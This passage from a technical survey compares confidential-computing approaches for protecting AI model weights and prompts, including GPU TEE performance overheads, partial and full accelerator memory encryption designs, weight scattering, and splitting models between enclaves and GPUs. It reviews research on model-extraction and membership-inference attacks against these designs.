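That wait can matter even when the copy is tiny. After each step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the processor, and it sits idle if the program that schedules the next step has to wait for them. Serving software adapted to confidential mode has a separate thread do the waiting (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). In one of Yin and Wang's tests, 1,138 small copies caused 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. Changing one scheduling setting in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, recovered 57%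 of the speed lost in text generation.

### Starting up and loading a terabyte

A confidential server has to pass attestation and agree on keys with its GPUs before it can load the weights. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. Start-up time is less well documented, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure it. Yin and Wang report that opening encrypted channels for eight loading processes took 5.2 seconds and closing them took 3.9 seconds.

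The time needed to load 1 TB of weights follows from Yin and Wang's transfer rates:

| Transfer to a B300 | Measured rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, one process | 55.48 GB/s | 18 seconds |
| Confidential, one process | 11.26 GB/s | 89 seconds |
| Confidential, several processes | 34.18 GB/s | 29 seconds |

With one process, protection adds 71 seconds to loading, which is 0.08% of the time if the server then runs for a day. A steady slowdown of 3% would take 43 minutes over the same day. Loading matters more for a service that often starts and stops machines. With a restart every hour, the 71 seconds would be 2% of each hour.

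The real delay could be shorter, because 1 TB has to be divided among at least four B300s. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption for one GPU uses only about one processor core at a time, so several GPUs can load in parallel. Eight GPUs, each receiving 125 GB at 11.26 GB per second, would finish in about 11 seconds if the disks could supply data that fast.

Poor loading software can slow model loading far more than encryption does. In confidential mode, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Yin and Wang's loader, which keeps several encrypted channels open, took 8.4 seconds. The weights take up roughly 60 GB, so the default loader moved about 0.2 GB per second. At that rate, 1 TB would take about 80 minutes.

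### The delay before the first token

A model first processes the whole prompt (*prefill*), then generates the reply one token at a time (*decoding*). Sending the lawyer's 40 KB contract to the GPU takes negligible time, even with encryption.

A stored KV cache is much larger. If the service keeps the contract's 0.7 GB cache for DeepSeek-V3 in processor memory, copying it back to the GPU takes 62 milliseconds at the confidential rate, compared with 13 at the unprotected rate. In a test that kept moving caches in and out of the GPU, Yin and Wang measured a 131% increase in the delay to the first token. The same scheduling setting reduced the increase to 2%.

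The evidence on long prompts is mixed. Asad and Grunseid found that GPUs sharing a model lose most time exchanging data during prefill, so long prompts with short replies are among the cases with losses of 30% to 40%. In Nvidia's tests, however, the average loss of throughput over seven load levels was 2.8% with prompts of 8,192 tokens and 4.9% with prompts of 1,024. The tests used different models, and Nvidia's replies were 1,024 tokens long, so any delay in prefill was spread over more decoding. Nvidia says it also measured the delay to the first token, but its table of results omits it.

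### Steady throughput, and who measured it

| Measured by | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues, university researchers with support from Intel | One H100 | 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second |
| Nvidia, the chipmaker | B300 | 1% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Asad and Grunseid, Confidential.ai | B200 | 1% to 3% with well-configured software, 30% to 40% with standard software |
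| Yin and Wang, Phala | B300 | 13% to 27% fewer tokens per second |
| Verma and Drean, Tinfoil | B300 | From about 1% to over 100% more time per token |

Confidential mode reduced performance by an average of just under 4% across the 14 configurations in Nvidia's table. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of unprotected performance, which only two of the configurations reached. Nvidia ran Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, on a version of the serving program SGLang patched for confidential mode.

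Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells private inference and so benefits from low overhead figures, but it also published high ones. It ran the open model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unadapted vLLM. A single request with a short prompt took 118% more time per token. With 32 simultaneous requests and long prompts, the increase fell to 49% because each launch did more useful work. On a smaller model and a single B300, software that Nvidia had adapted reduced the increase to about 1%.

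These results are more consistent than they seem, since the sellers all trace the loss to launches and copies and find that better software removes much of it. But a customer who just switches on confidential mode could get a result much closer to Tinfoil's than to Nvidia's. The individual figures are also rough. Most of Tinfoil's inference results, like Yin and Wang's main ones, come from single runs. Asad and Grunseid first measured a 16% loss on a workload that actually lost 2%, because earlier tests had left the GPU in a bad state.

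Figures for older chips can be misleading too, because a faster GPU finishes its calculations sooner and the fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. With the same vLLM software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on the slower RTX PRO 6000 and about 26% on the B300. All the Blackwell figures above come from people with a commercial interest. Chrapek and colleagues' lower figure is for a single H100.

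Protection adds little to the use of other resources. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in energy use. The driver reserved a fixed 700 MB of a B200's about 183 GB of memory.

### Running the model on a processor alone

Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama 2 models entirely on Intel server processors, which avoids the link to a GPU. On one processor, SGX reduced throughput by 4.8% to 6.2% and TDX by 5.5% to 10.7%. Running in a virtual machine, even an unprotected one, accounted for 1.8 to 5.4 percentage points of the TDX reduction. The main cause of the rest was memory encryption, which the processor must perform throughout the calculation.

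Larger models need more than one processor's memory, which increases the overhead. With two processors, TDX reduced performance by 12% to 24%, partly because the processors encrypt the link between them. SGX's overhead reached 230%, mostly because the software could not place data near the processor that needed it.

For small jobs, a processor can still be cheaper. At Google's cloud prices, generating a million tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as on a processor with TDX. The processor's price advantage disappeared once the server handled 128 requests together, or when the prompts were longer.

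A CPU is also much slower than a GPU. In *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment*, Dong and Wang (2025) got 69 tokens per second from a 14-billion-parameter model on an unprotected GPU and 3.4 on a CPU inside TDX. Their comparison was rough, since the smallest model ran faster inside TDX than on the unprotected CPU, but a twentyfold gap is too large for that to explain.

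### Models on several GPUs

When GPUs split each layer of a model among them, they must exchange partial results at every layer. Asad and Grunseid served MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, and lost about 3% on eight B200s but only 1.5% on four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so it is better to use no more GPUs than the model needs.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the overhead to encryption on NVLink, but Verma and Drean's comparison suggests that encryption is only part of the explanation. Confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange on Blackwell, which encrypts NVLink, and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which does not. Verma and Drean suspect a fixed set-up delay in Nvidia's closed firmware. Blackwell also loses a feature that lets the switches between GPUs add up partial results, because the switches are outside the protected boundary and cannot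 read the data.

That boundary leaves a gap in attestation. According to Yin and Wang, the host runs the program that configures the switches, and a customer's attestation covers neither this program nor the routes it sets.

Protection slows models more when they need several servers. Chrapek and colleagues cite a transfer rate of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second without protection, because the data has to pass through the processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, and Nvidia's published results don't cover it either.

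### When the model does not fit

Software can also keep part of a model in processor memory and move it to the GPU when needed, one *page* at a time. *LÆGIS*, a paper by Yang and Jog for the computer architecture conference ISCA 2026, examined how this works on a real confidential GPU. When the GPU needs a missing page, it interrupts the processor, which encrypts the page and sends it over. The driver encrypts only 1.3 GB per second on this path, far less than when it loads weights in bulk. In one test program, encryption took more than 70% of the time the processor spent handling these requests.

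The driver can't encrypt pages in advance, because both sides number their messages to prevent replay. A page encrypted early would have the wrong number if the GPU requested another page first. LÆGIS instead keeps a separate number for each page in the GPU's protected memory, so the processor can encrypt pages in any order when it is otherwise idle.

In simulation, programs ran 2.22 times faster on average with LÆGIS than on the current confidential system, and 2.74 times faster when the driver fetched neighbouring pages more aggressively. The current system is slow, so these speedups do not show how close LÆGIS comes to unprotected speed. The test programs were mostly standard numerical routines, not large language models. No current GPU has the hardware that LÆGIS requires.

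### What companies offer in late 2026

On 21 October 2026, Nvidia announced *Confidential Bare Metal*, which runs on a dedicated server without the cloud company's hypervisor. Nvidia now has three ways to deploy confidential computing, according to *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网). The cloud companies CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale support the technology, and Google Cloud is extending its support to machines with 72 Blackwell GPUs. Cohere plans to add bare metal to Model Vault, its service for running Cohere models on machines reserved for one customer.

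Nvidia's product page describes who controls each environment:

| Offer | What the boundary encloses | Who is outside | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machines | One customer's virtual machine and its GPUs | The host's operator | Running |
| Confidential containers | Each pod, a small group of programs that Kubernetes manages together | The host's operating system and hypervisor | Offered, with a published reference architecture |
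| Confidential bare metal | A dedicated server that the model owner operates | The infrastructure provider | Announced in October 2026 |
| Model Vault's encrypted tier | A confidential virtual machine and its GPUs | The cloud provider and Cohere | Running since September 2026 |

Bare metal suits a developer who wants to hide model weights from a data-centre company. It protects that developer's users less, because the developer operates the machine and is inside the protected boundary. Users still have to trust the developer with their prompts unless the developer adds further protection.

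The October announcement also covers Grace Blackwell racks, although Nvidia's own comparison of its processors lists no confidential computing for Grace. The product page doesn't explain how the protection works on these racks. Nvidia may be relying on the customer's control of the whole machine instead of a TEE in the processor. That would be weaker against someone who can probe the server's memory.

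Cohere's encrypted tier uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP together with Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Kerner reports that it costs the same as the standard version. Cohere says every reply comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the service repeats the check for each request or runs it only when the machine starts.

### Whole machines or chosen parts

All these products protect a complete server, virtual machine or group of programs. None is sold as a way to shield only chosen layers or values of a model. The lack of such a product is weak evidence about demand, because companies build on the protection chips already provide, and customers have no narrower option to buy.

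The measured overhead of full protection on a busy, well-configured Blackwell server is only a few percent, so selective protection could save no more than that. Leaving the weights unencrypted would mainly shorten loading, which took 71 seconds in the example. A scheme that splits each request between a TEE and an unprotected GPU might run slower than full protection, because it adds more of the transfers that cause most of the delay.

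Chrapek and colleagues note that most earlier designs put only part of a model in a TEE, on the grounds that TEEs were slow. That reason still holds for accelerators without a TEE and for models too large for one protected server. Tinfoil's results show that it also holds for lightly loaded services whose software has not been adapted to TEEs, although improving that software would often be simpler than leaving part of the model exposed.

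## Encrypting only part of an accelerator's memory

A confidential H100 decrypts the weights once, as they arrive, and then relies on access control to protect them. Access control does not stop someone who can probe the wires between an accelerator and its memory chips. Encrypting the memory would stop them, but the accelerator reads a language model's weights again for every new token, so the cipher would constantly have to decrypt data as fast as the memory supplies it. Zuo and colleagues concluded in 2020 that hardware ciphers were too slow for this. Their design, SEAL, encrypts only the data a thief would need most.

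### The bandwidth gap

SEAL is meant for devices such as self-driving cars, whose owner can open the case and attach a probe. Their accelerators use GDDR, a fast type of memory in separate chips beside the processor.

In an ordinary computer, the speeds of encryption and memory are fairly well matched. The hardware AES engines that Zuo and colleagues surveyed handled 1.5 to 19 GB per second, while DDR4, a common type of processor memory, carried 12.8 to 25.6 GB per second. GDDR5, a type of graphics memory, carried 160 to 336 GB per second. Their simulated GPU had six memory controllers, each with one engine that processed 8 GB per second, for a total of 48 GB per second. Adding engines would be difficult because each takes up more than a square millimetre, and memory controllers get less than a tenth of the chip's area.

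Encrypting all memory made the GPU's matrix multiplications 45% to 54% slower. Counter mode did not help, because the encryption engines could not handle the volume of data and fetching counters added to the traffic. A counter cache big enough to help noticeably would have been twice the size of the GPU's main cache.

### How much can be encrypted at full speed

A simple bound shows what partial encryption can gain. Suppose that a fraction f of the memory traffic needs encryption, the engines can process E gigabytes per second, and the memory bus can carry B. The rest of the traffic bypasses the engines, and both paths work in parallel. If the accelerator moves T gigabytes per second in total, the engines have to process f × T, which cannot exceed E. The total cannot exceed B either, so

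T ≤ min(B, E/f)

With E = 48 and B = 160, the limits are:

| Share of traffic encrypted | Limit set by the engines | Highest total throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 48 GB/s | 48 GB/s |
| 60% | 80 GB/s | 80 GB/s |
| 50% | 96 GB/s | 96 GB/s |
| 30% | 160 GB/s | 160 GB/s |
| 10% | 480 GB/s | 160 GB/s |

The bus can run at full speed only if f is 0.30 or less. (The width and clock rate of the simulated bus actually give about 177 GB per second, which lowers the threshold to 0.27.)

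With everything encrypted, the bound limits memory traffic to 30% of the bus's speed, a loss of 70%. Zuo and colleagues measured a smaller loss because they counted the instructions the GPU completed per clock cycle, and a program that does not fill the bus slows down less. If the encryption engines were the only bottleneck for the matrix multiplications, those programs needed about 87 to 104 GB per second without encryption and could have run at full speed with roughly half of their traffic encrypted.

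Real hardware can also do worse than the bound. Zuo and colleagues varied the encrypted share for two kinds of layer in an image model:

| Encrypted share | Convolutional layers | Pooling layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% of unprotected speed | 54% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% |

By the same calculation, these layers needed about 74 and 89 GB per second. Half of either figure is within the engines' 48 GB per second, so the bound predicts no loss at a 50% share. The remaining loss probably occurs because the two paths do not overlap perfectly. Each engine serves only its own memory controller, so requests can queue at one engine while another is idle.

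### Which half to encrypt

Encrypting only the weights would not hide them. A layer multiplies its input by its weights and passes the results, called *activations*, to the next layer. (Activations include a language model's hidden states.) A thief who sees a 3 go into a single multiplication and a 12 come out can tell that the weight is 4. A real layer has many more weights, but the thief can solve for them with enough inputs and outputs. In matrix form, Y = Xω, where X is the inputs, Y is the outputs and ω is the weights, so ω = X⁻¹Y when X is invertible.

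SEAL therefore encrypts weights together with the activations they multiply. Most layers in its test models are *convolutional*. They take in a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers, and each channel has its own group of weights. SEAL chooses what to encrypt as follows:

1. It adds up the absolute values of the weights in each group and ranks the groups by this sum.
2. It encrypts the groups with the largest sums. Earlier research had shown that a network can lose its smallest weights and regain its accuracy after retraining, so Zuo and colleagues expected those weights to be of little use to a thief.
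3. For each encrypted group, it also encrypts the matching input channel. The accelerator does this as soon as the previous layer has produced the channel, so the plaintext never crosses the memory bus.
4. It encrypts the first two convolutional layers, the last one and the final layer completely, because a thief may know what goes into the model and what comes out.

Suppose that a layer has two input channels and computes

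output = hidden input × hidden weight + visible input × visible weight

If the visible input is 2, the visible weight is 3 and the output is 26, the thief can work out that the two hidden numbers multiply to 20. They could be 4 and 5, or 2 and 10, so the thief can't be certain of either, but full encryption would have concealed their product too.

Programmers use a special command to reserve memory for data that should be encrypted, and one bit per memory line marks whether the controller should use the encryption engine. SEAL also stores each counter next to its data, in an extra memory chip like those used for error correction. The controller then doesn't have to fetch counters separately, which made the GPU about 7% faster than it was with SEAL's partial encryption and ordinary counter mode.

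### What a thief could do with the visible half

Zuo and colleagues tested how much the visible weights would help an attacker who also knew the model's architecture. They compared the results with a *black-box baseline*, which is what an attacker can achieve by seeing only the model's answers.

The researchers trained three image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, on 45,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The simulated thief had another 5,000 images, made 40,000 variations of them and used the stolen device to label the variations. The thief then replaced the model's missing weights with random numbers and trained only those weights until the copy imitated the original.

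| What the thief could see | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| All weights | About 94% |
| 80% of weights | About 80% |
| 60% of weights or fewer | About 75% |
| No weights | About 75% |

A second test used the copies to design *adversarial examples*, pictures with tiny changes that make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. About 20% of the examples made with a black-box copy also fooled the original. The rate was similar or lower when at least half of the weights were encrypted, but it rose quickly when less than 40% were. Zuo and colleagues therefore chose to encrypt 50% of the weights in each partly protected layer.

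The rates below the baseline point to a weakness in the test. Extra information cannot leave a thief worse off, because he can ignore it. The simulated thief must have used the visible weights badly in these cases, perhaps because the attack kept them fixed, and a better attack might get more out of them. The same doubt applies to schemes that shield the largest weights in an enclave.

At the chosen setting, SEAL ran the three models 5% to 7% slower than an unprotected GPU, while full encryption ran them 30% to 38% slower. Because SEAL fully encrypted some layers, about 55% to 61% of the memory traffic still went through the encryption engines, well above the 30% bound. The slowdown stayed small only because these models did not use the memory bus's full bandwidth.

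A language model generating text comes much closer to using all the memory bandwidth. On the same hardware, a program that needed all 160 GB per second would get at most 79 to 87 GB per second with SEAL, so it would run at about half speed. Encrypting a smaller share would reduce the slowdown, but in the tests, security began to fail below 40%.

SEAL is also designed only to stop a thief who listens to the memory bus. The operator of a rented machine can also run software on it, which only access control can stop. Zuo and colleagues leave tampering with memory to other techniques, and they assume that the thief usually knows the model's inputs and outputs already. That assumption is reasonable for a car's camera, but the lawyer in the earlier example needs to keep the input secret. With SEAL, many of the activations computed from the contract would cross the bus unencrypted.

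### Making full encryption cheap

Other researchers have tried to reduce the overhead of encrypting all of the memory. Much of the overhead of full protection comes from counters and tags, which add memory traffic. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) showed in *MgX* that an accelerator can avoid storing counters.

A general-purpose processor has to store its counters because it cannot predict how often a program will write to an address. A neural network is more regular. Its weights change only when someone loads a new model, and the accelerator typically writes each layer's output once per input. MGX therefore calculates the counter from what the accelerator is doing:

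- For weights, it uses the number of the loaded model.
- For activations, it joins the number of the input to the number of the layer. The output of layer 7 gets the number 41‖7 for the 41st input and 42‖7 for the 42nd, so the pad is different each time.

In MGX, two registers on the chip replace all the counters in memory. An attacker cannot replay the registers' values, so MGX does not need the tree that protects stored counters. It also computes one tag for each kilobyte instead of each 64-byte line. In simulations of four image models, MGX slowed inference by less than 1%, while a conventional scheme like the original SGX slowed inference by 15% and training by 24%. Unlike SEAL, MGX encrypts all the data and also detects tampering and replay.

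*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) retested MGX with other models and smaller tagged blocks. The average slowdown was about 11% with one tag per 64 bytes and 3% to 4% with one per 512 bytes. The paper's own design combines all of a layer's tags into one, which is small enough to keep on the chip. Each tag depends on its block's position, so an attacker cannot rearrange the blocks unnoticed. This design's slowdown was negligible in simulation.

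Xuan and colleagues also want to avoid building many AES engines. One engine produces a 16-byte pad at a time. Using the same pad for a whole memory line would be unsafe because neural networks contain many zeros, and encrypting zeros reveals the pad. Their design makes several pads from one by XORing it with different combinations of the *round keys*, the intermediate keys that AES derives from its main key. They argue that this is safe because the round keys look random. But those keys stay the same until the main key changes, so the pads in a line are related in a way that standard counter mode avoids. The method needs independent analysis before anyone uses it to protect valuable weights.

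*SecNPU* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests full encryption on language models running on a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built for neural networks. Peng and colleagues found that earlier designs lost much of their time because the NPU depended on the main processor for security checks. The tags depend on memory addresses, and software often rearranges the weights when it moves them to the NPU, so the system also had to recompute the tags. SecNPU checks the tags itself and keeps a small table of the original addresses so that the old tags stay valid. It transfers the tags while the model processes the prompt, when the memory is less busy.

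For ten models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, SecNPU took 13.3% longer on average than an unprotected NPU. Two earlier designs took 38.0% and 70.9% longer. The added hardware increased the chip's area by 1.63% and its power use by 6.6%.

The case for encrypting everything is also strong on small devices, where the processor and the accelerator often share memory. Naskar (2026), in *Tessera*, copied every weight of three small models from the shared memory of an Nvidia Jetson board, using only ordinary administrator access. Tessera would decrypt each line of memory as it enters the accelerator. Computing the pad needed to decrypt a line took 4 to 17 nanoseconds on the three test platforms, and fetching data from memory took 39 to 72, so the pad would be ready before the data arrived. Naskar projects that memory would run at 98.4% of its unprotected speed, but nobody has built the chip.

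### Why these results may not carry over to large accelerators

All four full-encryption designs were tested or modelled with slow memory:

| Design | What it encrypts | Memory speed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | About half of the weights and the matching activations | 177 GB/s | 5% to 7% |
| MGX | Everything | About 21 GB/s | Under 1%, or 3% to 11% in the later test |
| SecNPU | Everything | 20 GB/s | 13.3% |
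| Xuan and colleagues' design | Everything | 10 to 20 GB/s | Negligible |
| Tessera | All weights | About 22 GB/s | 1.6%, projected |

Three of SEAL's engines could encrypt all the traffic on a 20 GB per second memory bus without slowing it. MGX and its successors remove most of the extra traffic for counters and tags, but they don't show that a cipher can keep up with a large GPU's memory.

Accelerator memory has become much faster since 2020. Nvidia's Rubin GPU reads its memory at 22 TB per second, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Matching that rate would take 2,750 of SEAL's engines. Xuan and colleagues list a faster engine that processes 16 bytes per clock cycle, and at 1 GHz, 1,375 of those would be needed. At their figure of 165 picojoules per 16-byte block, the encryption alone would use about 227 watts. Their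 hardware estimates assume an old manufacturing process. A modern chip would need less power, but still a considerable amount.

The overhead of encrypting a GPU's main memory is probably not prohibitive for GPUs with separate memory chips, although *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) calls it prohibitive without measuring it. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 encrypts data on its way to such chips, and in tests by Phala's researchers it ran about 10% slower in confidential mode, from all causes combined. If the card encrypts its memory only in that mode, memory encryption accounts for at most that 10%.

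Researchers disagree about whether Nvidia's fastest Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 does, while Jain and colleagues write that Hopper and Blackwell only control access to their memory. Asad and Grunseid say in their introduction that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their list of what the B200 encrypts covers only copies over PCIe, commands and traffic between GPUs. None of them tested the memory, so a customer worried about physical attacks would need an answer from Nvidia.

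### Scattering weights instead of encrypting them

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, avoids the cost of encryption by leaving the weights in plaintext and hiding their order. Serving software normally stores a model in long continuous stretches of memory, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins and ends. CloakLM makes this harder in three ways:

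- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights across the GPU's memory in pages of 2 MB, and can move them again while the model runs.
- It fills the spare capacity of the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

The GPU keeps its own record of where each page is, so the model runs as before. Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of the model stored in continuous stretches of memory fell from 91% to 2%. They found no measurable delay per token, and each reshuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The meaningless traffic added 9 seconds to loading for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds for the largest.

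The CloakLM paper also reports attempts to rebuild models from copied memory. These recovered up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not recover even 64 MB in the same time with it. CloakLM's extra PCIe traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to over 8 minutes, a delay that would matter little to an attacker with access for a day. In a simulated probe of the PCIe link, CloakLM reduced the accuracy of a stolen two-way image classifier from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

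These tests show that CloakLM defeats particular methods of reconstruction, not that the weights are secret. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". A properly encrypted page reveals nothing useful without the key, but under CloakLM each page still contains 2 MB of genuine weights. If a thief found a way to recognise neighbouring pages, he would not have to try every one of the enormous number of possible page orders.

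CloakLM's protection also depends on trusting the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers, because anyone who controls them can look up where the pages are. It could therefore help a model owner who controls the server's software but fears a probe or another customer's machine. It doesn't protect against a cloud company that runs the hypervisor. It also doesn't protect prompts, because it scatters only the weights. A copy of the GPU's memory would still include the KV cache computed from the lawyer's contract.

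## Keeping only some layers or weights inside the enclave

*Partition* runs the sensitive part of a model in a TEE on the processor and the rest on an unprotected accelerator, with intermediate values passing between them. The accelerator never receives the sensitive part. Partial memory encryption still sends every weight to the accelerator, so the accelerator has to be trustworthy.

Many partition designs are for cloud servers, where the main aim is to hide users' inputs. Others are for phones and desktop computers, where the aim is usually to hide the model. The operator is then the device's owner, who controls its operating system and may want to copy the model, like the hospital in the earlier example. Suppose a developer puts the last layer of an image classifier in an enclave. The GPU runs all the earlier layers on a photo, the program copies the result into the enclave, and the enclave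 applies the last layer and returns a label such as "cat". The operator can read every weight outside the enclave and every value that enters it.

Developers accept this exposure to gain speed. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, cite slowdowns of up to 50 times for a model that runs entirely in a processor's TEE, and a TEE that calculates about 30 times more slowly than a GPU. If a fraction f of the arithmetic runs in such a TEE, and transfers take no time, the model needs

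30 × f + (1 − f)

times as long as on the GPU alone. With 1% of the arithmetic inside, it takes 1.3 times as long. With 20% inside, it takes 6.8 times as long, so partition only pays off if the sensitive part is small.

### Five ways to choose the sensitive part

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15 designs, sorted ten of them into five families and tested one design from each family. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of their study, also lists each design's original purpose.

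| Design | What the enclave holds | Original aim |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | Hiding whose data trained the model |
| Serdab | The first four layers | Hiding users' inputs from a cloud server |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights, and the non-linear layers | Preventing copying |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | Preventing copying and tampering |
| ShadowNet | The non-linear layers | Preventing copying |

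Serdab hides the first few layers because their output still resembles the input. DarkneTZ hides the last layer because the last layers reveal the most about individual training examples. Magnitude and SEAL's ranking both rely on the idea that the largest weights matter most to a model's answers.

ShadowNet separates layers by type. *Linear* layers multiply their input by weights and do nearly all the arithmetic. *Non-linear* layers apply a simple function to each number, such as replacing negative values with zero, and need little enough computation to run in a TEE. ShadowNet leaves the linear layers outside the TEE but disguises their weights by transforming and reordering them. SOTER also lightly disguises its exposed layers by multiplying each one by a hidden number.

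DarkneTZ leaves the weights outside the TEE readable, as *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) points out. Later researchers have mostly moved away from such designs. *Amulet* (2025) says that shielding only some layers weakens protection to gain speed, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) calls the approach "crude". According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), partitioning in recent work on language models usually means running light operations inside the TEE and keeping disguised weights outside it.

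### An attacker with a public model

Partitioning a model works if the exposed part gives the operator no advantage over the black-box baseline, in which the whole model runs in the TEE and only its answers are visible.

Earlier tests had suggested that exposing part of a model didn't help an attacker copy it, but they assumed an attacker without outside help. In the test of SEAL, for example, the attacker filled in the hidden parts with random numbers. Developers often start from a public pre-trained model and train it further on private data, and an attacker can download the same public model. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who combined the exposed parts of the private model with a public model of the same type, then trained the result to imitate the private model's answers.

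The main benchmark used three image classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, each trained on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and UTKFace. UTKFace contains faces, and the others contain everyday objects and animals. The models returned only a label, without a confidence score. The attacker's query limit was below 1% of the number of training images, which means fewer than 500 queries for CIFAR-10.

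For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, an attacker's copy of the fully shielded model classified 15.4% of test images correctly. The copy reached 70.1% with DarkneTZ and 79.3% with SOTER. Without any protection, the attacker had the original model, which scored 81.6%.

The researchers also tested *membership inference*, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. For a medical model, a correct guess could reveal that someone was a patient. Half of the test records were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The black-box attacker did no better than that.

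The table gives the average results over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, as multiples of the black-box baseline:

| Protection | Accuracy of the copy | Accuracy of membership guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the TEE | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOTER | 3.76 | 1.16 |
| Magnitude | 3.91 | 1.25 |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92 | 1.28 |
| Serdab | 4.03 | 1.34 |
| ShadowNet | 4.28 | 1.39 |
| None | 4.28 | 1.39 |

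In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues summarise these results as 3.76 to 3.92 times the baseline for copying, compared with 4.24 times without protection. For membership, they give 1.16 to 1.28 times the baseline, compared with 1.36 times without protection. These ranges leave out the two weakest designs. ShadowNet did no better on average than no protection, because the attacker could recover 95% of the disguised weights.

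The fourfold advantage depends heavily on the small number of queries, which made the black-box copies very poor. In SEAL's test, the black-box attacker trained on 45,000 labelled images and reached about 75% accuracy, so even the unprotected model, at 94%, was only 1.25 times as accurate. A more robust measure is how much of the gap between full protection and no protection the attacker closed. For copying, the attacker closed 84% of the gap with SOTER and 100% with ShadowNet, and the other designs fell in between.

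Serdab was meant to hide users' inputs, so it is also a little unfair to judge it by how well it prevents copying. It is fairer to criticize DarkneTZ, because it was meant to prevent membership inference and the attacker still closed about 72% of that gap.

Li and colleagues added two larger classifiers, ResNet-34 and VGG-19, bringing the total to 20 combinations. Copies then reached 3.85 to 4.56 times the baseline, against 4.57 with no protection. Among the exceptions, Magnitude held the copy of ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 to 14.3%, close to the baseline of 12.1%. But when ResNet-34 was trained on CIFAR-100, the copy reached 74.7%, against a baseline of 17.2%.

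### Why a cut after training fails

Zhang and colleagues blame the order of the steps. All five designs first train the model on private data and then look for the sensitive part. Each weight of the finished model can be written as

private weight = public weight + change from private training

Training changes weights throughout the network, so private information spreads through all the layers. If the enclave hides only the last layer, the changes in every other layer stay exposed. An attacker can then use the public model to get a good approximation of the hidden weights.

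A developer could respond by putting more of the model in the TEE. The researchers therefore searched for the smallest share of the arithmetic that each family had to shield to reduce the attacker's success to the black-box baseline. They left out ShadowNet because it has no setting for adjusting that share.

| Part shielded | Average share needed against copying | Average share needed against membership inference |
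|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82% | 17% |
| First layers | 95% | 68% |
| Largest weights | 91% | 56% |
| Random layers | 95% | 42% |

Shielding the last layers needed the least in the TEE on average, but it still needed the whole model there in eight of the twelve cases. By the formula above, a model with 82% of its computation in the TEE would take 24.8 times as long as on the GPU alone. Shielding everything would take 30 times as long, so partitioning would save only 17% of the time.

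The share that needed shielding was also unpredictable. For AlexNet trained on STL-10, it was enough to shield the last layers, which accounted for 39% of the arithmetic, while AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 needed 100% shielded. A developer would have to attack each new model to find its safe setting, and a better attack could later make that setting unsafe.

Membership inference was easier to prevent. Hiding the last layers was enough, and these accounted for an average of 17% of the arithmetic. This supports DarkneTZ's decision to hide layers at the end of the model, though not its decision to hide just one.

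### Separating the secret before training

Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, reverses the order:

1. The developer takes a public model as the *backbone* and leaves its weights unchanged.
2. The developer adds *slices*, small private modules that connect layers of the backbone. Each is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds into.
3. Only the slices learn from the private data.
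4. The training program removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, repeating this for as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary model's.

The TEE runs the slices and the backbone's non-linear layers, and the GPU runs the backbone's linear layers. The operator can read the weights on the GPU, but those are already public. The TEE also masks the values it sends to the GPU, because an operator who saw a slice's inputs and outputs could train a replacement for it.

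An earlier, simpler design, eNNclave, kept the last layer private and replaced all the others with public ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its accuracy fell by an average of 34%.

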